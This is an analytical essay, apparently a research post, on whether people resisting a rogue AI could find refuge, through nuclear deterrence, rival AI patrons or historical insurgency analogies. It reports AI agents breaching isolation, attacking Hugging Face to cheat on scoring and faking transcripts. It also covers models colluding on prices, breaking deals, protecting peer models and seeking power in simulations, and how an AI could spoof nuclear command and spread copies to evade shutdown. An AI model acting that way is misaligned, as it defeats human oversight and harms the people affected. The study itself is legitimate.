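Even if a host kept an AI out of its own networks, drones flying from a neighbour's airfield could still kill the resistance members it shelters. The host would have to shoot the drones down or deter whoever sent them from sending more. Nuclear weapons are the strongest deterrent a government can have. Pakistan's may have helped to keep an American army out, but they did not prevent American drone strikes or the raid that killed bin Laden.

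Nuclear deterrence depends on the second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Ten warheads on a submarine that nobody can find deter an attack better than a hundred at one known base, because an enemy might be tempted to destroy the base in a single strike, but the submarine would survive.

To protect a host from an AI, an arsenal would have to meet four requirements:

- The weapons must survive the AI's attempts to find, destroy or intercept them.
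- The host's orders must reach the crews, and the AI must be unable to block or forge them.
- The AI must value something that the weapons can hit.
- The AI must believe that the host would use them for the sake of its guests.

Most of the published debate about AI and nuclear weapons concerns the survival and command of nuclear forces, and the attacker is nearly always a government with better AI than its rival. Any conclusion drawn from that debate about an AI acting alone is an inference.

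### Finding every submarine at once

Nikita Lalwani, who worked on technology policy at the White House, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, think AI probably will not end countries' ability to reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, they said a government might try to prevent retaliation by destroying all of a rival's weapons at once, cutting the rival's leaders off from their forces, or shooting down whatever missiles were left.

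Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to destroy. Radar barely works through seawater, the oceans are noisy, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the hunter would need an enormous number of sensors, some in waters where the defending navy could wreck them. That navy could also jam signals or play recordings of a submarine to mislead the search.

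Russia and China can move missiles on large trucks. AI is well suited to spotting the trucks in satellite images, but both countries can respond by covering them with netting, deploying dummy trucks and driving faster, none of which needs advanced AI.

The attacker's biggest problem is that it must find every weapon. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 20 hidden launchers and the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. Its chance of destroying all 20 is only about 36 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.7 per cent chance against each. It also can't rehearse the attack, and missing a single submarine could leave as many as 200 warheads.

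*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that nuclear weapons have been protected mostly by the cost of finding and destroying them, which AI could bring down. If an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, the defender is at a disadvantage. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the rival still pays $1 million for a missile, the defender has the advantage. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper for the country that leads in AI. That country could then afford enough radar satellites to spot the wakes of submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and interceptors in orbit.

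Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, puts the number of orbiting interceptors at about 100,000. The United States has 44 interceptors today, all on the ground. Pimpale estimates that a country with a big enough lead in AI would take two to five years to build what it needed.

The tenfold saving is the weakest part of this case. Pimpale supports it with the accounts of two rocket companies, where production took 31 to 51 per cent of spending and research and administration took the rest. Even if AI did all the research and administration for nothing, costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production, which includes welding, assembly and materials. Pimpale expects production to provide some of that saving, because it also employs engineers and inspectors, and because most of the price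 of many parts covers research and testing.

Better AI would also help the side that is hiding. The Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, describes fake images in a satellite feed and underwater drones that imitate a submarine. Edward Geist of RAND has argued that AI may act as a "fog of war machine" and so let nuclear deterrence hold, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

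For an arsenal like Russia's or America's, Lalwani and Winter-Levy have the better case, at least while rivals have time to respond to each other. They accept that a very sudden advance could change the answer. The most dangerous kind of advance might be software that found launchers in data a government already had, because nobody outside that government would see it happen. Pakistan and North Korea have a smaller margin for error because they keep most of their warheads on land and have far less land than Russia in which to hide them.

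### An attacker with no voters and no air force

At least some of this would still apply if the attacker were the AI itself, since the physics of seawater would be the same and netting over a road would be just as cheap.

The political restraints would mostly disappear. Lalwani asks whether an American president would risk the country on a machine's estimate of where all of China's weapons were. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945 and did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate it. An AI would have no public to answer to. It might still hesitate if it doubted its information, but only if a surviving submarine could do it serious harm.

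An AI that existed only on networks would have no missiles, satellites or interceptors. It could build them, but that would take years and other governments would see the launches. It could instead use the forces of a nuclear-armed state. If it had to persuade that state's leaders to attack, their fear of retaliation would protect the host as it does now.

An AI in every country's networks could also read both the satellite images collected by countries looking for submarines and the repair schedules and food orders of the navies hiding them. No government has had that advantage. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly. But the people who maintain and supply the weapons do use networks.

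### A letter the AI cannot edit

An AI could neutralize a host's nuclear weapons without destroying them, by disrupting the command systems used to order a launch. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to do this, though he is very unsure how well they would work. Nuclear powers protect these systems heavily and keep several ways of sending the same order. Lalwani counts more than 150 separate systems in the American network, while the Modern War Institute cites an estimate of more than 250. An intruder would probably have to remain undetected inside the network for a long time, and testing its methods there would risk discovery.

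Those obstacles would be smaller for an AI that the host's own army had installed to watch for attacks or advise commanders. A commander who received two contradictory orders, both in the president's voice, would probably do nothing, so the AI might be able to prevent a launch without silencing anyone.

Governments have long planned for losing contact with their nuclear forces. Each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister, which the captain opens only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system for ensuring retaliation if the leadership is dead. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike automatically if an attack endangered its command system. Goldstein and Salib expect more countries to adopt such "dead hand" systems, or to let more people order a launch, if they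 think AI threatens their arsenals. They warn that these changes would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

An AI might also set off a dead hand if it could fake the signals the system responds to, such as explosions or silence from the capital. The British letter is safer because nobody can change it remotely, but it is meant for the end of the country, not a raid on some fugitives.

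A host with well-hidden weapons might do best to send its orders by courier. A two-day delay in retaliating would matter little if the weapons could survive that long. A country that has to fire before incoming missiles land has no time for couriers, and it needs sensors and communications that an AI might corrupt. Hiding the weapons well would therefore also make them easier to command.

### What could a missile hit?

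Nuclear weapons could threaten the machines an AI runs on, even though it has no cities. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that developing the most advanced AI takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. An AI that still depended on a few such data centres would have a great deal to lose in a nuclear strike.

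Running a trained AI takes much less hardware than training it, and the AI can make copies of itself. Suppose it runs in 40 data centres in 20 countries, and a host destroys ten of them (again, the numbers are invented). The AI would lose a quarter of its computing power until it could rebuild, but it might lose no knowledge, because copies would survive elsewhere. The damage could therefore be temporary, unlike the deaths a country would suffer in a nuclear attack.

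To threaten the AI's existence, the host would have to find and destroy every copy. Dispersal would protect those copies, just as it protects the submarines a country keeps for a second strike.

Some possible hosts could not reach the main targets, because much of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Pakistan, for example, designed its longest-range missile to reach all of India, and the missile's published range is about 2,750 kilometres.

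A host with longer-range missiles would have a worse problem, because the data centres are among other people's homes. One of the largest clusters in the world is in the suburbs of Washington. A strike there would kill many thousands of people who might themselves be victims of the AI, and if the American government still controlled its own missiles, it might well retaliate. The AI would know this, so it would have little reason to believe the host's threat. It could make the threat even less believable by putting its computers next to hospitals or in countries the host depended on.

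A host could try to attack electronics instead of people by detonating nuclear weapons in space, which creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage equipment on the ground. Vermeer (2025) considers this option in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* and thinks it would be unreliable, because ordinary buildings provide some shielding and nobody can predict the effects without trying it. The pulse would also badly damage the power grids that people need, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of an attack on them.

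In a rough example, Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that Pakistan had about 170 warheads in January 2025, and North Korea about 50.

Vermeer does not address how to deter a rogue AI, though he thinks deterrence is probably a critical part of any strategy. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a weak state could threaten to explode its whole stockpile on its own territory, risking a nuclear winter in which crops would fail. That threat needs no missiles and might frighten a government whose people depend on crops, but an AI could mostly ignore it if its power supply and workforce did not depend on harvests.

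The AI would be easiest to threaten early, when it still relied on a few large sites and on people to run them. But a serious threat would give it a reason to disarm the host first. In Saklakov's model, an AI facing even a small, steady chance of shutdown can gain by attacking to remove that risk.

### Stopping the AI before it exists

"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the vulnerability of the same data centres to deter governments from building such an AI. The paper argues that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's project to develop AI that could dominate it, secretly at first, then by open cyberattack, and as a last resort by bombing the data centres. If each side knows that the other can do this, neither should race ahead. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold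 War's mutual assured destruction.

Wildeford and Delaney reply in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence stable. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and its victim usually knows who launched it. AI improves gradually, so a rival can't easily tell which advance goes too far, and some projects may be hard to detect. The owner of a bombed data centre can rebuild it or move the work elsewhere. China might also be afraid to sabotage an American project, because American policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

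Other critics have raised different problems. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a country loses about as much by stopping a project as by having a rival wreck it, so the threat may not deter anyone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that security would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals but weak enough to let rival governments in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became hard to sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

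In their September 2025 reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that many of these objections judge MAIM by the wrong standard. They argue that MAIM is meant to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to punish an attack afterward as nuclear deterrence does, so it doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike, and sabotage can work even if nobody knows who did it. They do propose a red line, the point at which AI systems develop their successors without people. They say that under most projections rivals would have months or years to act after that point, and that a country that raced ahead anyway would have to spend heavily to protect its project.

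The reply addresses attribution better than it addresses the fear of escalation. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres still risks nuclear war, whether the aim is punishment or prevention. Some researchers at RAND would rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience, and Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also emphasises resilience.

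MAIM would be most useful for preventing the need for a resistance. It works by threatening sabotage to put pressure on governments that can still cancel an AI project. After an AI had escaped their control, there might be nobody who could cancel it, and sabotage would simply be an attack on the AI. To deter the AI, the host would instead have to leave its machines alone for as long as it left the refuge alone, even as the AI grew and the host became less able to threaten it.

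### Risking a nuclear war for guests

Even a host that could hurt the AI might not be willing to do so for the foreigners it shelters. Winter-Levy says contests between nuclear powers depend less on strength than on which side cares more and will take the greater risk. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's wealth, yet they have had little success in forcing it to give up what it values. Nuclear threats are most believable when a country's territory or the survival of its government is at stake.

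Nuclear threats are much less believable when made to protect others. Goldstein and Salib note that America's nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Ukraine's fate did not matter enough to Americans to risk a Russian counterstrike. Fugitives would usually matter even less to a host than an ally does.

Suppose a host values its own survival at 100 points and the fugitives it shelters at 5, and expects a nuclear war to destroy it. The AI can be confident that the host will not start such a war to save them. The host could threaten something smaller, such as putting its missiles on alert, with a 2 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war. Its expected loss would be 2 points, less than the value it places on the fugitives, so the AI might believe the threat. But if the AI would lose only 10 points in a nuclear war, because most of its copies are elsewhere, its expected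 loss from the same risk is 0.2 points. It would still kill the fugitives if it valued their deaths at more than that.

The host could treat any attack on its soil as an attack on itself. Pakistan's experience suggests that this would deter an invasion but not a raid.

An AI could also avoid anything that looked like an attack. It might have the fugitives' supplier arrested in a neighbouring country, or pay a local rival to kill their commander. Neither act would justify a nuclear response, and the refuge could be empty before the host decided that the AI had done enough to warrant one. The host would also have to be sure who was responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants playing senior American officials had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. It reports that identifying the attacker emerged as a key need.

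A host could leave its red line vague. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this can work, and point out that no rival has taken down the American power grid even though nobody knows exactly how the United States would respond. Vagueness probably discourages attacks on that scale, but it is less likely to protect a single resistance commander.

### Nine possible umbrellas

Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Together they have a little over a quarter of the world's land and nearly half its people, so a refuge in one of them would not have to be small, though several would make poor hosts.

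The United States and China have the strongest AI industries. If a single AI emerged, it would probably come from one of them, and it would have good reason to take control of both before pursuing people in mountain refuges elsewhere. Britain, France and Israel are small, rich and full of networked equipment, and Britain also depends on American-made missiles.

Russia looks strongest on paper because it has a huge arsenal, missiles that can reach any continent and vast areas where few people live. Pimpale doubts that Russia will develop a significant AI industry and expects its armed forces to rely on freely available models several years behind the best. That might leave Russia less exposed to the AI, or less able to notice what the AI was doing.

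India and Pakistan have high mountains and large populations that are partly offline, but each would have to worry that the AI would offer to help its rival. North Korea is the least connected of the three and has resisted outside pressure for decades, but it relies on China for trade and might well imprison any foreigners who arrived.

That leaves perhaps four plausible hosts, each with a serious weakness. Alliances could in principle extend nuclear protection to other countries. NATO's founding treaty treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, but Pimpale thinks it is extremely unclear whether Britain and France would fight China even if China attacked the United States. Britain and France would have less reason to risk destruction over a drone strike on foreign fugitives in a place such as the mountains of Albania. Many of the other remote places where people might hide, such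 as those in Nepal and Bolivia, are in countries with no nuclear weapons and no ally that has promised to use them in their defense.

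## Would rival AI systems make room for human refuges?

A country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally would have nobody to protect it from a single AI. If several AI systems had conflicting goals, one of them might protect it. Pakistan sheltered the Taliban mainly because it feared India, and an AI could have an equally selfish reason to shelter people who were fighting its competitor.

Such a patron could make up for many of a host's weaknesses. It could hunt for intruders in the ministries' networks, warn of approaching drones and supply the missiles to shoot them down. The risk of a wider conflict between the two AIs might also deter an attack on the host. This is conjecture about systems that do not exist, but the superpowers protected weak allies in roughly this way. Cuba's communist government survived the Cold War about 150 kilometres from Florida, largely because the Soviet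 Union armed and subsidised it.

A government that accepted an AI's help in sheltering fighters would still be a third state, at least at first. If the AI ran the country itself, the fighters would be living under a different AI. Outsiders might find it hard to tell the two cases apart, because a government that depends on an AI for its defence can't easily refuse it anything.

### What would keep the patron interested?

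The arrangement would last only while the AIs remained rivals and the patron found the people useful or valued them for their own sake. The patron would also have to gain more from the damage to its competitor than it lost by sheltering them.

People could at first be useful to rival AIs for jobs that machines do badly. A person can enter a building, inspect it and cut a cable without a radio link that could be jammed. Rival AIs might want to sabotage each other's data centres, much as governments would under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and local people who hated the owner would be easy to recruit. Better robots would gradually make human helpers unnecessary. An AI that valued people for their own sake would be a far safer patron, because it would still have a reason to shelter them.

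Suppose a patron AI loses 2 points a year by sheltering humans, and its competitor loses 10 as a result (these numbers are invented). If the patron values each point its competitor loses as half a point gained, it gains 5 and loses 2, for a net gain of 3. With five AIs instead of two, the competitor's losses would benefit all four of its rivals, and each would prefer that another AI shelter the humans. So a world with more AIs would have more potential patrons, but each would have less reason to become one.

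### A market for people

The economist Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, makes the most developed argument that competition between AIs would protect people. He grants most of what pessimists assume. His AI gives human welfare no weight, wants resources, and in most of his cases is far too strong for any government to punish. He asks when it would still leave people something. In his running example, the AI makes paperclips and needs zinc, which people own.

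He begins with an AI that a government can still punish. The AI does best if it steals zinc and goes unpunished, and worst if it is punished for stealing. The threat of punishment works only if punishing the theft would harm people less than tolerating it. In that case, the AI buys the zinc instead, and people have little need for a refuge.

Thompson then removes the punishment and adds other AIs, equally strong, in control of neighbouring areas. Now people can move. If the local AI takes everything, they leave for good and its income falls. It can avoid this by "skimming", which means taking little enough that they stay. The AI prefers to skim if

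δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Here S is the AI's income in the year it takes everything, T is its yearly income from skimming, and s is its yearly income after people have left. The AI's patience, δ, is the value it puts on a point of income next year relative to a point now, and lies between 0 and 1.

Thompson gives no numbers, so suppose S is 100, T is 60 and s is 20. Taking everything gains the AI 40 points this year but loses it 40 in every later year. It skims if δ is at least 0.5. At a δ of 0.9, skimming is worth 600 points in total and taking everything is worth 280.

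Suppose that most people can't leave, so the AI still gets 50 a year after plundering them. It then skims only if δ is at least 0.8. The protection therefore depends on how easily people can move, and an AI could stop them, as East Germany did by building the Berlin Wall in 1961 after about three million people had left for the West.

In Thompson's next case, people have no exit, whether because they can't flee, because one AI is much stronger than the others, or because the AIs collude. The AI in effect has a property right in everything people will ever make. If it is patient, it "taxes" them, leaving them enough to have a reason to keep working. The condition has the same form as before, but here s is low because people who have lost everything produce less. Thompson says people do worse in this case than when rivals are nearby, but he uses the same symbols for their losses in both cases,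 so the model does not show how much worse.

Thompson's bleakest case is an AI that gets only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have insecure claims to the same zinc. People respond by producing only enough for themselves, which leaves almost nothing to steal. The AI then either ignores them or pays in advance for more. If trade is worth 40 points to the AI and the next best use of its effort is worth 30, it pays as long as it values later delivery at 75 per cent or more of immediate delivery. He takes the idea from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

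Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

### Good for workers, less so for fighters

The model gives decent support to the idea that rivalry between AIs would help people who produce something. A rival AI gains their output when they arrive, and the option to leave protects even those who stay. It also makes an AI's promises easier to believe, since an AI that broke them would lose its workforce.

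A few thousand fighters hiding in the mountains, however, would supply a rival AI with no zinc. They would be valuable to it for the harm they do to its competitor, and the model leaves out that harm. Nobody in the model resists an unstoppable AI either, because they would lose something by resisting and achieve nothing. An AI that could ignore poor farmers would be less likely to do so if they blew up its power lines.

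Thompson argues that even an AI better than people at everything would want their labour, because its own computing power would have better uses. But it would want that labour only if the work were worth more than the land and energy needed to keep the workers alive. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. The animals could still pull ploughs, but tractors had made their work worth less than their feed.

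Rivalry could also make an AI less patient. Suppose an AI with a δ of 0.95 has a 20 per cent chance each year of being destroyed by a competitor. A point of income next year is then worth 0.76 to it now. That is below the 0.8 needed for it to spare people who mostly couldn't leave, so it would plunder them. Thompson does not discuss war between AIs, but his model implies a trade-off for people seeking an AI's protection. Fighters are most useful to a patron when the AIs are close to war, but workers are safest when each AI expects to survive for a long time.

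### When patrons settle

A patron that shelters people only to hurt its competitor would close the camps in return for a large enough concession. In the earlier example, the patron gained 3 points a year from the shelter and its competitor lost 10, so any concession worth between 3 and 10 points a year would leave both AIs better off. If the fighters did twice as much damage, the competitor would offer up to 20, so fighting well would increase what the patron could get for giving them up.

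The deal would fail if each AI cared only about being ahead of the other, because any gain for one would then be a loss for the other. It might also fail if neither trusted the other to keep its side, a commitment problem that would help the people in hiding.

States have made bargains of this kind. At an oil summit in Algiers in March 1975, Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, accepted the border that the Shah of Iran wanted along the Shatt al-Arab, the river at the head of the Gulf. In return, Iran stopped helping the Kurdish rebels in northern Iraq. The Kurds had come to rely on Iranian artillery to hold their front line, and Iran withdrew it within days. The CIA, which had been arming them since 1972 at the Shah's request, also stopped, and the rebellion collapsed within weeks.

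Saddam renounced the settlement in September 1980 and invaded Iran, which was soon supporting Iraqi Kurds again. The rivalry resumed after five and a half years, but the Kurdish army of 1975 had needed it to continue without a break.

When Yugoslavia closed the Greek border in 1949, it was less of a direct exchange. After his split with Stalin, Tito badly needed Western trade and loans, and he began receiving American aid that same year. Competition between the superpowers made Yugoslavia safer, but the Greek guerrillas it had sheltered still lost their war, so a host can benefit from rivalry without the people it shelters benefiting too.

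The Greek communists had been a bargaining chip before. Winston Churchill wrote that in October 1944 he handed Stalin a note proposing that Britain have 90 per cent of the influence in Greece, and Stalin ticked it. Two months later British troops were fighting Greek communists in Athens, and Stalin did nothing to stop them.

Some settlements between rivals do protect a weaker ally. Nikita Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba in 1962 without consulting Fidel Castro, but he obtained an American promise not to invade. Moscow sought that promise because it wanted Cuba to survive as an ally. A patron can also break a settlement to help its client, as Pakistan did when it signed the Geneva accords and went on supplying the Afghan fighters. Such cheating would be harder if the other party to the deal could read the host's files.

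### A bargain in fiction

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagined AIs making such a deal in *AI 2027*, a work of fiction written as a forecast. In one of its two endings, the United States and China each have a superintelligent AI, and neither system is loyal to its country. The Chinese system is weaker and prefers a guaranteed share of the future to the risk of losing a contest, so the two agree to design a common successor. They present it to both governments as a way of enforcing a peace treaty. The successor later kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down survivors in bunkers.

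In the other ending, the American AI has been made safe, and the Chinese AI then betrays its own government in exchange for resources in deep space.

The story is not evidence that AIs would behave this way, and it has only two serious contenders, one clearly ahead, which is about the easiest situation in which to strike a deal. But a joint successor might solve the commitment problem. If two AIs could build a single system that pursued both their goals, and each could check the other's work, they wouldn't have to trust each other afterwards. Two human rulers can't merge this way, and nobody knows whether AIs could. Saklakov leaves open whether two misaligned AIs would cooperate against people or compete with each other.

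### Do today's models collude?

The systems in *AI 2027* are far more capable than any that exist, but researchers have begun to test what happens when models from different developers compete. In July 2026 Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, run rival vending machines for a simulated year. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the models could email each other under pseudonyms, and they began coordinating prices after learning that their machines would stand on the same busy street.

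Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost the sellers $1.50 a bottle. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026). Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for the OpenAI model and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also recognised that fixing prices could break American competition law, but later moved towards similar schemes anyway.

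These models readily colluded against their customers and betrayed each other. The betrayals are slightly encouraging for a refuge, because an AI that cheats on a price floor might also cheat on a promise to expel someone. But one broken promise would be enough to destroy a camp, whichever AI broke it. The models were also playing for only a few thousand simulated dollars, and systems with more to lose might keep their agreements better.

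Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether models would join a secret alliance in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*. They offered twelve models a private channel or secret hints to share with one partner in a game, and said openly that this was unfair to the other players. Ten of the models accepted at least 98 per cent of the time.

Models readily picked partners made by other companies. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 accepted offers of secret hints, they chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their partner 97 and 95 per cent of the time. Claude turned down every invitation, so only the remaining 3 and 5 per cent led to a working alliance. One model's refusal can therefore block a lot of collusion. But Claude's refusals depended on the wording. When Zeng and Rudzicz offered the same private channel in neutral language, without calling it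 unfair, Claude accepted every time.

The models' instructions mattered too. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time when told to maximise its survival and points, but only 14 per cent of the time otherwise. Zeng and Rudzicz tested only four small models in actual play, so the experiment mostly measures willingness to collude rather than skill at it.

Collusion also has to last. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI sellers set prices repeatedly without talking to each other, mostly using copies of DeepSeek-R1, and measured how far prices rose above the competitive level.

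| Sellers | Price rise |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One large model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Collusion nearly vanished with five sellers, though three colluded even more successfully than two. It also failed when Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a simpler algorithm that learns by trial and error, because the two couldn't interpret each other's signals. Pairing language models of unequal size made little difference to collusion, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following, rather like the two AIs in *AI 2027*.

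If these results carried over to much more powerful systems, which is very uncertain, people would be safest among five or more AIs that differed in design, patience and information. A world with one strong AI and one weaker one would offer less hope than it seems to. Systems that could talk, inspect each other or build a joint successor might overcome the differences that kept these sellers, which couldn't communicate, from cooperating.

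In Thompson's model, patience stops an AI from plundering people who could leave, but in Keppo and colleagues' experiments it also lets sellers collude. Very patient AIs might therefore spare people's lives and also agree to send back anyone who ran away. American states had such an arrangement before the Civil War, when the law required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery. After Congress tightened the law in 1850, thousands went on to Canada, which was not bound by it.

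### Seven hundred agents and one attack

A much larger case of AI agents working together occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents on a set of hacking tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main purpose of the attack seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, so that the agents could cheat.

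The agents were well organised. One assigned work to hundreds of others, and they developed conventions for claiming a job or calling a halt. Some put their own task at risk by running experiments to gather information for the rest.

None of this shows that rivals would cooperate. The agents all came from one developer, and Redwood Research, which had a staff member on the investigation, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity. Most of the rest came from a single internal model. The agents also shared a goal, since a general way of fooling the scorer would help every agent with an impossible task. The attack is better evidence that copies of one AI would find each other and act together, which would make a single AI more dangerous and make it harder for people to create rivals by splitting one up.

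A host with an AI patron would badly want to know whether the patron was in secret talks with the enemy, but the patron's own logs might not show it. METR found that agents had successfully faked parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

Models may also side with each other against people. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model evaluated misbehaved in some way to protect another model. But none of these studies tested whether an AI sheltering people would hand them over if a rival AI offered it something in return, which is the choice that matters most here.

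### Refuge without freedom

People sheltered by an AI might survive without being free. A refuge keeps the adversary out, but to be free they would also need to be able to choose their own aims, including aims the AI sheltering them disliked.

Thompson considers the possibility that an AI enslaves people. He argues that a patient owner would still provide food, healthcare and education wherever these raised output, and would have no reason for pointless cruelty. That may be right, but this protection would last only while people were profitable, and an owner would hardly spend money on keeping alive people whose main ambition was to overthrow it.

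A rival AI could use human fighters in a similar way. Congressional investigators led by Otis Pike concluded that Washington and the Shah had wanted the Iraqi Kurds to fight just hard enough to drain Iraq without winning, and had not told them so. An AI patron would have an even stronger reason to prefer a long stalemate, because people who had defeated one AI might turn on the next. It could ration weapons, as Pakistan did, and would know far more about each commander than ISI did.

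According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three of Anthropic's Claude models behaved deceptively and sought power when running simulated vending machine businesses. A later model behaved better, but its successor, Claude Fable 5, was a step back. These were only simulations, but an AI patron that wanted power over the fighters it sheltered could get it by making them depend on a single source for food, electricity and ammunition.

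The obvious defence against control by a patron is to have more than one. Pakistan found the Taliban harder to control once they could also turn to Iran and Russia. People under an AI's protection would be in a better position if they could refuse an order, grow their own food, or move to another AI's territory without asking permission. If they could do none of these things, their situation would be hard to distinguish from that of the people they had left behind.

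Even a heavily controlled client can sometimes break away. The Afghan Taliban depended on Pakistani shelter for two decades, then retook Afghanistan and soon defied Pakistan. Iraqi Kurds had more difficulty after Iran withdrew its support in 1975. More than 100,000 fled to Iran, which took many of them in but no longer let them fight. Their movement survived, and Iraqi Kurds have had their own regional government since 1992, but they got it only after Iraq invaded Kuwait and the United States went to war with Saddam for its own reasons.

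## What is a refuge worth against an opponent that never leaves?

Afghan fighters held on until their enemies went home. Refuge gave them time, which helped because the enemy grew weaker or lost interest. An AI present in every country's networks would have no home to withdraw to, so people hiding from it could not count on outlasting it.

### How shelter helped the Afghans win

Neither the Soviet Union nor the United States lost Afghanistan in a decisive battle. The Taliban even lost the opening campaign of their war. Between October and December 2001, the United States and its Afghan allies drove them from every city they held. Their leaders crossed into Pakistan and rebuilt the movement there, and by 2006 they were running a large insurgency in southern Afghanistan. Without a border to cross, they might never have recovered from that defeat.

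Survival let the fighters keep doing damage. The Soviet Union lost about 15,000 soldiers in Afghanistan in nine years. The United States lost about 2,400 in twenty years and, by a Brown University estimate, spent more than $2 trillion. These losses alone did not threaten either country with collapse, but both governments eventually decided that the war was not worth the lives and money.

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, called the war in Afghanistan a "bleeding wound" in February 1986. That November the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, set a goal of withdrawing within two years. Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West and needed to repair a failing economy. The last troops left on 15 February 1989.

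Donald Trump's government signed an agreement with the Taliban in February 2020 to withdraw American troops. In April 2021 Joe Biden announced that he would bring them home, arguing that the United States should concentrate on newer problems such as competition with China. Polls found that most Americans wanted to leave. The last troops flew out on 30 August.

Public opinion had much less influence in Moscow, where censors kept most of the war out of the newspapers for years. So an adversary can withdraw without voters forcing it to, if its leaders conclude that the losses from staying outweigh the gains. An AI could in principle make the same calculation.

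Insurgents did not always win as soon as the foreign army withdrew. The Soviet-backed government in Kabul held out for three years after the Soviet withdrawal on Soviet money and weapons. It fell in April 1992, a few months after the Soviet Union broke up and the aid stopped. In 2021 the American-backed government collapsed two weeks before the last American flight out.

The table sets out these steps and asks whether each would work against a single AI. The answers are inferences.

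| Step in the Afghan wars | Against a single AI |
|---|---|
| Leaders and fighters survive a defeat by crossing a border | Possible, if a host will take them and the AI can't find them |
| They return and keep doing damage | Easier while the AI depends on a few sites, harder as it spreads |
| The adversary decides that the damage outweighs the gain | Possible for a small area, unlikely if the AI thinks its survival is at stake |
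| The adversary goes home | Impossible, though it might leave an area alone |
| Its local allies fall without it | Possible only where the AI stops supporting them |

Waiting might also help the AI more than the resistance. Suppose an AI starts with 100 units of computing power and adds 20 per cent a year (the numbers are invented). Saboteurs who destroyed 20 units a year from the start could hold it at 100. If they waited five years, it would have about 249 units, and they would have to destroy about 50 a year just to stop it growing. The Afghans could wait because the Soviet and American armies did not grow stronger the longer they stayed.

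### Opponents with nowhere to go

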